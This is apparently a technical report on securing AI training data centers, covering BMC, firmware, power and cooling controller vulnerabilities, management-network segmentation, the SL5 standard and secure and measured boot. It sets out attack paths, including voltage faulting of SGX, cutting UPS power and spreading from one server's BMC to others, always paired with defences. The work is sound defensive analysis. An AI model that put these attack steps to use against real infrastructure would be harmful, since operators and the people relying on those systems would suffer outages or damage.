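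Lowering the voltage had a less visible effect, because the processor kept running but made arithmetic errors. Chen and Oswald aimed these errors at SGX, a protected area in Intel processors that is meant to keep secrets even from the operating system. They caused wrong results 194 times in 253 tests over about nine hours. In 66 of the tests (26%), the wrong result let them calculate a secret RSA key. Intel had already blocked an older version of this attack by disabling the processor's own control for lowering the voltage. That patch did not stop this attack, because the commands reached the regulator by another path.

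The effects varied between motherboards. Two other Supermicro boards of the same generation crashed when the team lowered their voltage, but the team did not try to destroy them because they were on loan. On an ASRock board, an attacker needed only full control of the host to switch the regulator off. A remote restart then left the server in an endless start-up loop until someone disconnected the power by hand. Supermicro's next generation, the X12, already had signed BMC firmware and a filter on bus messages. Chen and Oswald found no working attack route on the one X12 board they examined.

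The PMFault paper recommends a voltage regulator with a voltage limit built into its circuits. Signed firmware and filters block the known routes, but a future flaw could open another. Expansion cards, including graphics cards, can also sit on the same bus as the regulator, so malicious firmware on a card could send it voltage commands without involving the BMC. On the X11SSL-CF motherboard, a jumper (a small removable connector) keeps the cards off the bus by default.

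### Flaws in power and cooling products

Attackers can switch off many servers at once by attacking the equipment that powers them. In 2023, Trellix's *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers* reported four flaws in CyberPower's DCIM software and five in Dataprobe's iBoot PDU. Both products had hard-coded passwords, login bypasses, and functions that passed a user's input to the operating system as a command. By combining the flaws, an attacker could take full control of either product and cut power to the connected machines. Both companies released fixes, and Trellix knew of no attacks at the time. The report also warned that an attacker could damage hardware by manipulating its power, but described no test of this.

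Later research found similar mistakes in larger equipment. Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* examines the cards that connect Vertiv's UPSs to a network. The card's web server decided whether a request needed a login by looking for certain text anywhere in the web address. An attacker could add that text to the address and use protected functions without logging in. AMI's Redfish flaw also came from trusting text that the sender controls. Claroty used the Vertiv flaw to set a new password and log in, which gave access to the command that turns off the UPS's output. The researchers powered a second-hand card from a laboratory supply and had no UPS, so they could not switch off real equipment. Vertiv has issued updates, and CISA advises operators to keep such devices off the internet.

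For cooling, Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* describes flaws in Trane's Tracer SC+, a building controller used in data centers. Its remote maintenance service sent a random code to anyone who connected and required the correct reply. The reply was calculated with a fixed formula that used no secret, so anyone who worked out the formula from the firmware could take full control. The service is off by default, so this flaw affects only sites that have turned it on. Among the flaws that didn't depend on this service, one let a stranger crash the controller's main program, and another gave access to the equipment connected to it. Trane fixed the flaws in version 6.3, released in March 2026.

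There is less evidence of real attacks. In April 2026, the Russian hacking group Killnet claimed access to 120,000 UPSs on 6,000 networks after an attack on a French data center and the power company Alpha Technologies. Claroty's survey repeats the claim, which the intelligence company Vecert relayed, but does not confirm that the group could switch off any of the UPSs.

### Why liquid cooling leaves less time

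Racks of AI accelerators produce too much heat for air to remove, so coolant flows through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. Schulz and Ye (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, describe racks that exceed 200 kilowatts. The coolant warms as it passes through:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (flow × heat capacity of the coolant)

Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. If water carried away all the heat from a GB300 rack running at its full 142 kilowatts, a flow of 3.4 kilograms per second (about 200 liters a minute) would warm by 10 °C. At half that flow, the water would warm by 20 °C. If the pumps stop, the heat stays in the chips, the cold plates and the small amount of coolant inside them.

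ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, puts the reaction time of air-cooled servers at 5 to 10 minutes. For liquid-cooled servers under full load, it cites measurements of about 30 seconds between losing coolant flow and throttling, when a chip slows itself down to reduce heat. In an experiment at Binghamton University, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia found that a cooling failure can lead to a shutdown in less than a minute (*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*). This experiment may be the source of ASHRAE's 30-second figure.

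Thirty seconds is probably too long an estimate for an AI cluster, because the measured servers had a rated heat output of at most 160 watts. A single accelerator can produce roughly 700 watts, according to *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on DCIM software. With the same mass of metal and coolant and the same safety margin, the time would fall to about 7 seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* puts the time for a high-power chip to reach its limit at under a second. Vertiv sells backup power for cooling systems, so it has an interest in a low figure, but even 30 seconds is too short for a person to read an alarm, find the cause and correct a setting.

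Cooling takes much longer to restore than power. *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off*, published in ACHR News, models an older, air-cooled site where the first generator is running 10 seconds after a power cut, but full cooling returns only after eight and a half minutes. Air-cooled servers might survive that gap. Liquid-cooled racks need battery-backed pumps and enough cold water in reserve, but Vertiv reports that most liquid-cooling installations have no dedicated backup power for cooling.

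Operators commonly install two pumps with automatic switchover, as ICT Today (2025) recommends. This protects against a broken pump but gives little protection against an attacker who controls the CDU, because the same controller can stop both pumps. Claroty similarly says that backup equipment of the same model often has the same flaw. Davis (2026), in *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance*, finds that liquid cooling spread faster than the standards for operating it.

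### Software that configures the whole cluster

A fabric manager controls the network between accelerators. On InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, a program called the subnet manager finds every switch and network card, assigns addresses and loads the routing tables. An attacker who loaded false tables could disconnect machines, or could slow training without breaking any connection by crowding traffic onto a few links. The subnet manager also assigns machines to partitions that keep customers apart, so changing a partition could let one customer's machines reach another's. Similar software configures the switches that connect the 72 accelerators in an NVIDIA rack.

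Provisioning servers hold the operating system images that machines install. In a typical network installation, a new server broadcasts a request, receives an address and the location of a start-up program, then downloads and runs the program. The traditional version of this process does not authenticate the reply, so another machine on the same network could answer with its own program. Secure boot can reject an unsigned start-up program, but it usually doesn't check the complete operating system image, the settings or the administrator login keys that come later. An attacker who changes the image can therefore infect every machine that installs it. Wiping an infected machine doesn't help until the operator rebuilds the provisioning server, because the machine will download the same image again.

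Fleet-management software is the only category in the table with a flaw that attackers are confirmed to have targeted on a large scale. HPE OneView manages servers, storage and networks from one place. One of its web functions accepted commands and ran them on the OneView machine without requiring a login. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-37164* lists versions 5.20 to 10.20 as affected and gives the severity as 10 out of 10. HPE disclosed the flaw in mid-December 2025, fixed it in version 11.0, and offered an emergency patch for older versions that blocks access to the function.

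Check Point's *Patch Now* reports that attempts to exploit the OneView flaw began on December 21, 2025. On January 7, 2026, the company recorded more than 40,000 attempts in 3 hours and 35 minutes, or about three per second. It attributed them to RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that floods websites with traffic and mines cryptocurrency. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the same day. Check Point blocked many of the attempts, and its figure does not show how many OneView systems the attackers took over.

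The botnet's operators probably wanted computing power, but Rapid7 warns that control of OneView also gives an attacker control over servers and their firmware on a large scale. It advises anyone running an affected system to assume that an attacker has already got in, since installing the fix doesn't undo changes the attacker has made. The flaw also shows why a function that runs commands needs its own check of who is making the request, even on a network that its designers expected to be private.

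### Shutdown, damage and quiet degradation

Most false commands to power or cooling equipment would cause a shutdown. Training jobs regularly save their progress, so the loss would be the work done since the last save plus the restart time. Guo and Tomlinson describe ways to recompute only the lost part of a training step when one machine fails. Those methods depend on the surviving machines, so they would help little if an attacker switched off a whole hall.

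Damaging equipment takes more effort, because an attacker has to push it past a limit that its designers tried to protect. PMFault shows that this is possible where the only limits are settings that software can change. Overheating is less likely to destroy an accelerator, because it shuts itself down, but Vertiv notes that memory, power regulators and storage may not be as well protected. Repairs can take far longer than recovery from a shutdown. In the extreme case of large transformers, lead times exceed two years, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*.

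Several physical safeguards work even when an attacker controls all the software:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Damage from excess current | The equipment behind it loses power |
| Voltage limit built into the regulator | Destruction by high voltage | Errors or crashes from low voltage |
| Temperature cut-out in the chip's circuits | A burnt-out chip | The job stops |
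| Pressure relief valve | Burst coolant pipes | Coolant escapes and flow may fall |
| Hand-operated valve or power bypass switch | A long outage while the controller is compromised | A short outage until someone reaches it |

A circuit breaker belongs in this table only if its trip point is mechanical. Many large breakers have electronic trip units, some of them networked, and an attacker may be able to change their settings. A temperature cut-out is likewise not an independent safeguard if firmware can raise its threshold. Most of these devices protect equipment by turning it off, so they reduce damage but cause a shutdown. An attacker who wants to stop the cluster can trip them on purpose.

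None of them reacts when every value stays within its limits but the cluster runs slower or makes occasional errors. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares two ways of dividing coolant among racks under the same maximum flow. The better method cut temperature violations by 56% but used 25% more pumping effort. The trials were evidently simulations, since a temperature in one reached 159 °C. The results suggest that an attacker could make chips throttle by sending coolant to the wrong racks, without setting off an alarm on total flow.

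A small slowdown in one rack can delay a large training run by days, because accelerators exchange results at every step and must wait for the slowest. If throttling in one rack reduces the speed of the run by 10%, a 60-day run takes almost 67 days. Staff may attribute the slowdown to an ordinary fault. *Cognitive Infrastructure* notes that an unusual rise in coolant temperature can mean a partly clogged pipe, and a CDU with a deliberately slowed pump would produce the same reading. To tell the two apart, operators need a flow meter whose readings do not pass through the CDU's controller.

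## Separating the management network and limiting what a stolen login can do

To misuse a controller, an attacker usually needs a network route to it and a way past its login. In June 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published joint guidance on protecting BMCs, which is still the main official advice. CISA (2023) warned that operators often overlook credentials, firmware updates and network segmentation (dividing a network so that its parts cannot freely reach each other). In the NSA's announcement, technical director Neal Ziring called effective defenses for these controllers "frequently overlooked" (NSA, 2023).

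According to SecurityWeek, the guidance advises operators to replace default passwords, check routinely for updates, monitor the BMC for unauthorized changes and put BMCs on their own VLAN. A VLAN, or virtual local area network, is a group of ports that a switch treats as a separate network. iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware* adds that only administrators' machines should have access to this VLAN. The agencies also want operators to protect unused BMCs, because someone may connect one by accident. A directive from the same month, which Moore includes in his timeline, gave US federal agencies 14 days to take exposed management interfaces off the internet. It did not bind private companies.

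Neither agency appears to have updated the guidance since. The closest official follow-up is the NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which has no detailed steps for hardening a BMC. Moore's August 2026 talk is more specific and ranks six measures, with switching off IPMI first and a dedicated network port for the BMC last. That order suits an existing fleet, where changing a setting is much easier than laying cable. The operator of a new cluster has good reason to start with the cabling, because it is hard to change later.

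### From one server to its neighbors

An attacker who fully controls the operating system on one compute tray, perhaps as a customer renting it, could spread the attack as follows.

1. The attacker creates an administrator account on the tray's own BMC through the system interface, which has no login.
2. With that account and a flaw in the firmware, the attacker runs code on the BMC.
3. The code contacts other BMCs over the management network.
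4. It gets into one of them through a flaw in the login, a guessed password or a password that both controllers share.
5. It restarts the host there from a disk image of the attacker's choice.

Moore's team found that an attacker could often gain full control of a BMC by chaining flaws, but that changing its firmware or taking over the host from there was harder. No public account describes this whole attack path in an AI cluster. The table shows where each defense would interrupt it.

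| Defense | Step it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the host's channels to the BMC | 1 | Memory bridges that the firmware leaves on |
| Installing firmware updates | 2 | Flaws that the supplier has not fixed |
| Blocking traffic between controllers | 3 | A route through a management server |
| Switching off IPMI | 4, if the attack relies on IPMI | Flaws in Redfish and other services |
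| Unique credentials | 4, if the attack relies on a shared or guessable password | Flaws that bypass the login |
| Separate cables and switch ports | None, because the attack crosses over inside the server | Any server whose host can control its BMC |
| Guarded entry point | None, unless BMCs accept commands from nowhere else | Attackers who are already inside |
| Approval by two people | None, unless every command must pass through the approval system | Commands sent directly to a BMC |
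| Logging outside the controller | None, but it can reveal steps 3 to 5 | Whatever happens before someone reacts |

Several standard defenses do nothing against this path, but they are still worth having because many attackers start somewhere else, such as an administrator's laptop or the company's office network.

### Separate cables and blocked neighbors

A physically separate management network has its own cables and switches, so an attacker on the office network, or on the network that carries the AI work, has no direct route to the BMCs. A VLAN achieves much the same result at lower cost, but one wrong setting on the switch, or an attacker who controls it, can reconnect the networks.

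Even with completely separate cabling, the two networks are still connected inside every server, because the host is on one, its BMC is on the other, and the two can exchange commands. Moore notes that servers also have an internal network link between the host and the BMC. Traffic on that link never passes through a switch, so a network firewall can't block or record it.

Switches can block traffic between BMCs, which limits the damage when an attacker reaches the management network. BMCs need to reach their management servers but rarely need to reach each other. Without this block, an attacker who compromises one BMC on a network of 1,000 can attack the other 999, and can exploit any flaw that requires no login on every BMC that has it. Moore therefore recommends giving each device its own VLAN where the network allows it.

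A large AI data center has too many BMCs to give each one a unique VLAN number. Standard VLAN numbers have 12 bits, which leaves 4,094 usable values, while a 100-megawatt site has about 10,000 compute trays with at least one BMC each. The operator can reuse the numbers in different parts of the building, or use switches that let each port reach only a gateway.

The management server remains reachable from the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which send it alerts and may download firmware from it. A compromised BMC can therefore attack the services that accept those connections. If the attack succeeds, the attacker controls a machine that is allowed to command every other BMC.

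### How a shared port defeats the plan

A network diagram may show every BMC on a closed management network even though some share the host's port and are reachable from the server network. Rules on the management network, however strict, do not block that access.

Moore found that the command for changing a BMC's port mode requires administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco controllers but only the lower operator rights on Huawei's. The intruder in the attack above has administrator rights after step 1, so on a board that supports both modes, they could switch the BMC to the shared port and later return through the server network without passing the guarded entrance.

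An operator can look for this problem by scanning the server network for BMC services. A BMC on a shared port has its own hardware address, so a switch can block it by accepting only the host's address on that port. This works less well where the host runs virtual machines with their own addresses, and malicious BMC firmware might be able to copy the host's address. A board without the shared connection avoids the problem, but the buyer has to choose it when ordering the servers.

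### Entry points, passwords and roles

In *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, Chamorro and Weekly write that Cloudflare's management networks can be reached only from inside its own data centers. Administrators must first log in through a central service and then connect through a jump host, a server that acts as the only entrance to the network. This stops someone who has stolen a BMC password but cannot get through the jump host, though it does not stop an attacker who takes over an administrator's computer after the administrator has logged in.

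To counter stolen credentials, Guo and Tomlinson propose continuously authenticating and authorizing every user and device. This is difficult with BMCs because, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, most of them do not integrate with a company's system for managing user accounts. If an employee leaves and the company closes their main account, any BMC passwords they know will still work.

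The usual remedy is to give every BMC a different password and keep the passwords in a vault, from which the jump host retrieves them without showing them to staff. A password stolen from one BMC then works only on that BMC, though a thief who breaks into the vault gets them all. Moore recommends a unique username as well, because some controllers return a password hash only for a valid username. Cloudflare disables the factory accounts and regularly changes the passwords of any permanent accounts.

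Changing passwords does not remove every credential. Moore found that one Huawei BMC card came with a default key for SNMP, a protocol mainly used for monitoring. The key was tied to an administrator account, and anyone who had it could restart the system or upgrade its firmware. Resetting the account's password left the key in place. In addition to listing accounts, an operator therefore needs to list every service on the BMC and the credentials each one accepts.

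Redfish uses a certificate to prove that an administrator has reached the real BMC, but Moore counted 13,669 devices with a private key that anyone could extract from published firmware. An attacker who has that key and can intercept the traffic could pose as the BMC and collect the administrator's password. In AMI's firmware, the published key belongs to the authority that issues certificates for logging in to Redfish, so an attacker could use it to make their own certificate. Operators can avoid both problems by installing their own certificates, which is one reason Cloudflare gave for moving to OpenBMC.

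Limited roles give less protection than their names suggest. IPMI has four account levels, and Moore compared the minimum level that suppliers' firmware lists for each command. By these listings, an operator account, one level below administrator, can control the power on 24 of 25 products and choose the start-up device on 25 of 26. The lowest-level account can use the host's text console on 19 of 22. Devices may be stricter than the listings, so data center staff should test what a "read-only" account can do before giving it to a monitoring program.

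### Switching off IPMI and the host's channels

Strong passwords defeat the guessing attack on IPMI but don't protect a session that is already open. Some BMCs identify a session only by its number and don't check where a command came from. In Moore's sample from company networks, 29,149 of 130,448 devices (22.4%) issued session numbers that were fixed or predictable. If such a BMC also accepts unprotected commands, an attacker can insert one into an open session, such as a monitoring program's, and the BMC will carry it out with that program's rights. Switching IPMI off prevents both this attack and the leak of password hashes, but older management tools may stop working.

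Other services still need protection. Moore's team found a flaw in one supplier's web service that let a stranger run commands with full control of the device. On HPE's iLO 4, the team attacked SSH, a service for typing commands remotely. The program that received each message misread very large lengths as negative, so they passed its length check. The team used this flaw to obtain the factory password without logging in. Changing that password beforehand would have made the stolen one useless, but the flaw would have remained. Switching off SSH, or blocking it for everyone except the jump host, would have been safer.

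Switching off the host's channels to the BMC blocks the attack at its first step. Moore also advises operators to block the relevant drivers in the host's operating system, and Cloudflare limits which applications on the host can contact the BMC. These restrictions can stop a compromised application, but an attacker with full control of the host can remove them. To stop such an attacker, operators need to switch off the channels on the BMC itself, and some products do not offer that setting.

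Operators also use the channel for updates and monitoring from the host, and Cloudflare kept it open for those purposes. Closing it does not remove the memory bridges that the Pantsdown vulnerability exploits, which require a separate fix. When Cloudflare checked its Quanta servers, it found that some firmware versions were vulnerable and others were not, so the server model alone was not enough to identify the vulnerable machines. Cloudflare had to test a patch and install it on the affected servers.

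### Approval by two people, and logs kept elsewhere

Requiring two people to approve dangerous commands limits what an attacker can do with one stolen login. The SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires this approval for privileged actions that each organization defines, especially those involving protected models or their encryption keys. Their main reason is that private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. On a management network, the rule could sensibly cover replacing firmware, changing start-up settings and sending any command to a large group of machines.

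The approval requirement has to be enforced at a point the attacker can't bypass. A BMC accepts a command from one valid login without checking whether a second person approved it. The operator therefore needs a gateway that holds the BMC passwords and forwards a command only after two people approve it, and the BMCs must reject commands from any other address. An attacker who controls the gateway can still send commands without approval.

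Requiring a second person's approval also causes delay. Under the NIST guidance that the SL5 standard builds on, organizations should consider the risk of waiting when safety requires an immediate response. Liquid-cooled accelerators can overheat in seconds, so an emergency shutdown cannot wait for a second person. If shutdowns are exempt, someone with a stolen login can stop machines but cannot replace their firmware. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

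Guo and Tomlinson also call for human approval of critical actions. Their example is releasing an AI model into service, and they don't discuss firmware or power commands.

Logs help an operator discover attacks that approval rules fail to stop. Cloudflare logs successful and failed logins, use of the BMC's interfaces, restarts and firmware changes. After learning of the flaws in its Quanta servers, the company checked for malicious activity and found none. Such a check can detect ordinary intruders but is less reliable against a firmware implant like iLOBleed, because the BMC's firmware also produces the logs.

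Copying each record immediately to another server prevents an intruder from deleting it. The operator can catch false records by comparing them with records from other equipment. If a BMC reports a restart that was not sent through the gateway, someone may have bypassed the gateway. Switches can record attempts by one BMC to contact another, which should almost never happen. Management traffic is light enough that an operator can realistically inspect all of it, unlike the traffic between accelerators.

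### What ordinary standards miss

An operator could follow an established security standard and still leave many of these gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data center where one owner trains frontier models. It found the standards effective in the settings they were designed for, which do not include AI training.

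The main mismatch between ordinary security standards and training clusters is in where traffic can be inspected. The standards mainly cover traffic that enters or leaves a data center, and rely on firewalls to inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, at speeds where inspection may be impossible and through equipment that has no place to put a firewall. The standards also cover checkpoints too little. These are saved copies of a model from which training can resume, so anyone who steals one has stolen the model.

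The analysis calls the management layer a "blast radius multiplier" because a break-in there can spread across the cluster. It recommends treating the management network as Tier-0, a label for systems that can control everything else, which means protecting the BMC network at least as well as the servers that hold the company's administrator accounts. The recommendation also covers firmware suppliers and update procedures.

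The foundation proposes an overlay, a document that adds requirements to an existing standard, starting from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems. An overlay is quicker to adopt than a new standard, but the analysis covers only training sites with a single owner. A company that rents servers to many customers must also deal with the possibility that an attacker legally controls a host.

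### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues have written an overlay of this kind for SL5. Their design uses a network with no connection to any outside network. This network contains weight enclaves, smaller zones that hold every system with direct access to a protected model's weights. Code can run in an enclave only after it has been tested and signed, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. AI models can run experiments with less thoroughly reviewed code, but only in confined machines outside the enclaves.

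The most distinctive measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Its effect follows from a simple formula:

time to copy a model = size of the model ÷ outbound speed

Copying a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) would take five years (about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds) if outgoing data were limited to roughly 50,000 bits per second. That is enough for about 1,000 English words per second, or one word per second for each of 1,000 AI agents sharing the connection in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers and sending out only summaries. They set no figure for the limit and acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

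The limit must also cover the management network. A one-gigabit management cable that left the enclave by another route could carry the same terabyte in hours. The standard's general rules would forbid such a cable, but it has almost no rules specific to BMCs, so an operator would have to apply the general ones. An air gap alone does not stop an attacker who is already inside from moving from one BMC to the next.

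Work inside these facilities would be slow. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance, including a supplier's technician, needs a continuous escort. Because hardware in large AI data centers fails so often, staffing repairs under these rules would be a significant cost. All outside data must first be screened in a separate staging area, so staff could not download an urgent firmware fix directly from its supplier.

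The design also restricts training across several sites. Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Transfers above the speed limit must travel on encrypted disks. Current methods of distributed training exchange results constantly, so they may be impossible under this rule. Thiergart and colleagues mention synchronizing once a day by physical delivery, but call the idea speculative. Outside the enclaves, buildings may connect through two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The standard leaves open whether even this would stop the most capable states. It also leaves open the isolation of power and cooling systems that several secure areas share.

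Because of these costs, the standard is not meant for every AI data center. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more as internal researchers than as a service to customers. The current version, 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, so that a company can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, expects that without extra effort SL5 will not be ready when automated AI research begins.

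Protecting secret knowledge brings burdens similar to those of protecting weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues find that protection against highly capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They leave each organization to decide which insights justify these measures.

### One-way links and RAND's inference data center

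A one-way link, or data diode, physically enforces the direction of traffic. A typical version has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a light sensor at the other, with no fiber for return traffic. No stolen password or software flaw can make the sensor transmit. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) propose an AI terminal that receives data only through such a link or a broadcast signal and does all its computing locally. They have applied for a patent on parts of the design, which gives them an interest in its success.

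The protection a one-way link provides depends on its direction. An inward link can deliver firmware files while preventing secrets from leaving by the same route, but a malicious file can still enter. An outward link can carry logs to a monitoring center without letting anyone there send commands back, but secrets could leave with the logs. In both cases the sender receives no confirmation, so it must send data more than once or add error-correcting information. An operator who delivers an update through an inward link also needs another way to learn whether it worked.

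RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines one-way links with strict partitions in a facility that only runs finished models. This work, called inference, requires questions to enter and answers to leave, so a single one-way link is not enough. The design controls exchanges between its partitions with formally verified protocols, which engineers have proved mathematically to follow their specification. Such a proof does not help if the specification is wrong, but it rules out whole classes of programming error, including accepting commands in the wrong order, which caused several of the IPMI login flaws.

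RAND concludes that operators can build such facilities now with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible. The two judgments probably differ largely because the newer one covers a narrower task. A facility that runs a finished model can keep its software fixed and include only the functions it needs, while researchers who train models change their code constantly. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim still needs to be tested in practice.

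Keeping the software unchanged makes tampering easier to notice but makes it harder to repair a flaw or install a better model. Limited connectivity rules out many ordinary uses, such as an assistant that searches the web, and restricted physical access slows maintenance. RAND therefore recommends these data centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

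## How a device checks its firmware at start-up

Network controls make it harder for an attacker to send firmware to a device. If malicious firmware gets in anyway, the next chance to stop it comes at start-up, when each piece of code can check the next before running it.

No earlier code can check the first piece of code that runs at start-up. Designers therefore put it where software cannot change it, usually in read-only memory inside a chip, and treat it as the root of trust. The maker cannot fix a flaw in this code with an update, which is a good reason to keep it small.

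### From the first instruction to the operating system

*Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes how a typical server starts. The BMC sets up the hardware and lets the processor run. The processor loads its UEFI firmware from a flash chip, the firmware loads a program called a boot loader from the drive, and the boot loader loads the operating system.

The table also lists the checks for a Linux server with Intel processors, where a feature called Boot Guard performs the earliest ones. The processors NVIDIA designs for its own racks don't use Boot Guard, but they need an equivalent chain of checks.

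| Code about to run | What checks it | Whose key |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in processor code | Nothing, because it is the root of trust | None |
| Boot Guard module | The processor | Intel's |
| Initial boot block, the first part of the UEFI firmware | Boot Guard module | The server maker's |
| Rest of the UEFI firmware | Initial boot block, if the server maker has programmed it to | The server maker's |
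| Shim, a small first boot loader | UEFI firmware | Microsoft's |
| GRUB 2, the main boot loader | Shim | The Linux distributor's |
| Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | GRUB 2 | The Linux distributor's |

An attacker who steals any one of these signing keys can insert code at that step and so control everything after it.

According to *Intel® Boot Guard*, the server maker writes a hash of its public key into fuses that can be written only once, so the processor doesn't need to hold the whole key. At start-up, the module reads the full key from the flash chip, hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. The processor copies the module into its internal memory before checking it, so an attacker cannot swap the code in flash after it is checked but before it runs.

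Boot Guard does not always stop a server that fails the check. Intel offers several profiles, which differ in what happens after a failure and in whether the processor also records a hash of the start-up code. A buyer therefore needs to ask which profile the server maker chose.

The UEFI Secure Boot standard applies from the shim onward. The firmware keeps a list of certificates and hashes it accepts, called db, and a list of those it rejects, called dbx. A program may run only if it matches db and does not match dbx. Most device makers put Microsoft's certificates in db, which, the security company ESET points out, largely lets Microsoft decide what may run during start-up. Linux distributors release new boot loaders too often to send each one to Microsoft for signing, so Microsoft signs the shim, which contains the distributor's own certificate, and the distributor signs everything that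 follows.

### Refusing bad code and recording it

Secure boot blocks code that fails a check. Measured boot lets the code run but first records its hash, called a measurement, so that someone can examine the record later. Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard* describes this as the main difference between the two. A server can use both at once.

Secure boot works without supervision, but it accepts every version with a valid signature, including versions with known flaws. Measured boot can distinguish between signed versions, but it protects the device only if someone compares the recorded hashes with known-good hashes (reference values) and acts on a mismatch.

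The record usually sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software cannot write a chosen value into the registers that record the start-up. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the value already there:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the chip joins the two numbers end to end. Only a restart sets the register back to zero.

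In a toy version with two-digit numbers, H joins the digits of the old value and the measurement, divides the resulting number by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the correct measurements of three stages are 12, 34 and 56, the register goes from 0 to 12, then to 70 (the remainder of 1234), then to 72 (the remainder of 7056).

| Measurements | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
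| 12, 34, 56 (correct) | 12 | 70 | 72 |
| 34, 12, 56 (first two stages swapped) | 34 | 17 | 10 |
| 12, 35, 56 (second stage altered) | 12 | 71 | 75 |

Each step includes the result of the previous one, so the final value depends on the order of the steps. This chaining also protects the record against code that runs later. In the third row, stage 1 records the altered stage 2 before running it, so the register already holds 71 when the malicious code starts. That code cannot set the register back to 70. It can only submit a false measurement for stage 3 to try to bring the register to 72.

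This is easy in the toy version, because a false measurement of 53 gives 7153, which leaves the remainder 72. With SHA-256, finding such a measurement is computationally infeasible.

The argument holds only if stage 1 submits the true hash of stage 2. Malicious code in stage 1 could submit 34 regardless of what stage 2 contained, so the code that takes the first measurement has to be part of the root of trust.

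Measurements are especially useful to customers who rent a whole server. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan et al., 2019) argues that a signature check shows only that a trusted party approved the firmware, while a measurement can show the customer that the provider has kept it up to date. In the paper's prototype, a server was ready in about three minutes, and checking measurements added roughly 25% to the preparation time.

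### Protect, detect, recover

A server that refuses to start is safe from malicious code but also useless. An attacker who corrupted the firmware of 10,000 compute trays could shut down a site even if secure boot blocked every altered file. Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST publication known as SP 800-193, therefore sets out three duties:

- **Protection** keeps firmware and important settings from unauthorized change, for example by accepting only authenticated updates.
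- **Detection** finds firmware or settings that have changed anyway.
- **Recovery** restores them to a good state, either after detection or when an administrator orders it.

Each duty needs its own root of trust, though one chip can provide all three. The 2017 draft by Regenscheid applies the duties to the main start-up firmware and to graphics processors, storage and network controllers, and service processors. It notes that one machine may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers. Recovery covers only firmware and its settings, not a damaged model checkpoint.

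A separate security chip can carry out these duties before the rest of the server runs. Google's Titan chip sits on the wiring between the boot flash and the component that reads it, which may be the BMC or the chipset. Savagaonkar and Porter describe the sequence:

1. When power arrives, Titan runs code from its read-only memory. This code tests the chip's memory and checks the signature on Titan's own firmware.
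2. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the contents of the boot flash. Meanwhile, the chip holds the rest of the machine in reset, a state in which no processor runs.
3. If the check succeeds, Titan releases the machine, which starts from the firmware it has just checked.

If the check fails, a chip in this position can overwrite the bad firmware with a good copy. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, the company's latest boards can rebuild the firmware of an entire machine from a single working Titan chip. They also keep the chip's power and reset wiring electrically independent of the rest of the board. Intel offers a similar feature, Platform Firmware Resilience, for other companies' servers (Intel, 2026).

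The good copy of the firmware must be stored where neither the host nor the BMC can write to it. It may also be months old, so the operator should update a restored server before returning it to service.

Google also uses measured boot to block machines that run unapproved software. Each machine needs a secret key to communicate with the others, and Titan decrypts this key only if the measurements match an approved set of software. In an example from Google Cloud, version A of the operating system's kernel has a flaw. Google releases version B, gives every machine a new key that works only with version B, and cancels the old keys. A machine still running version A is then cut off from the cluster until it has the update.

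The same method works for boot firmware and for Titan's own firmware. Titan derives a separate key for each firmware version. Each version can obtain its own key and those of earlier versions, but not those of later ones. An attacker who reinstalls an old version therefore loses access to anything that Google has tied to the new one. These descriptions date from 2024 and come from Google, so they are evidence of what the company designed, but not of how well the design has withstood attack.

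### Caliptra and the chips around the processor

Google warns that someone with physical access could bypass a separate chip that checks firmware by tampering with the wires that connect it to the rest of the board. Caliptra, an open-source design, avoids this by putting a root of trust inside the processor or accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022, according to Microsoft's announcement *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The complete design takes about 1.6 million logic gates, a tiny part of a modern accelerator.

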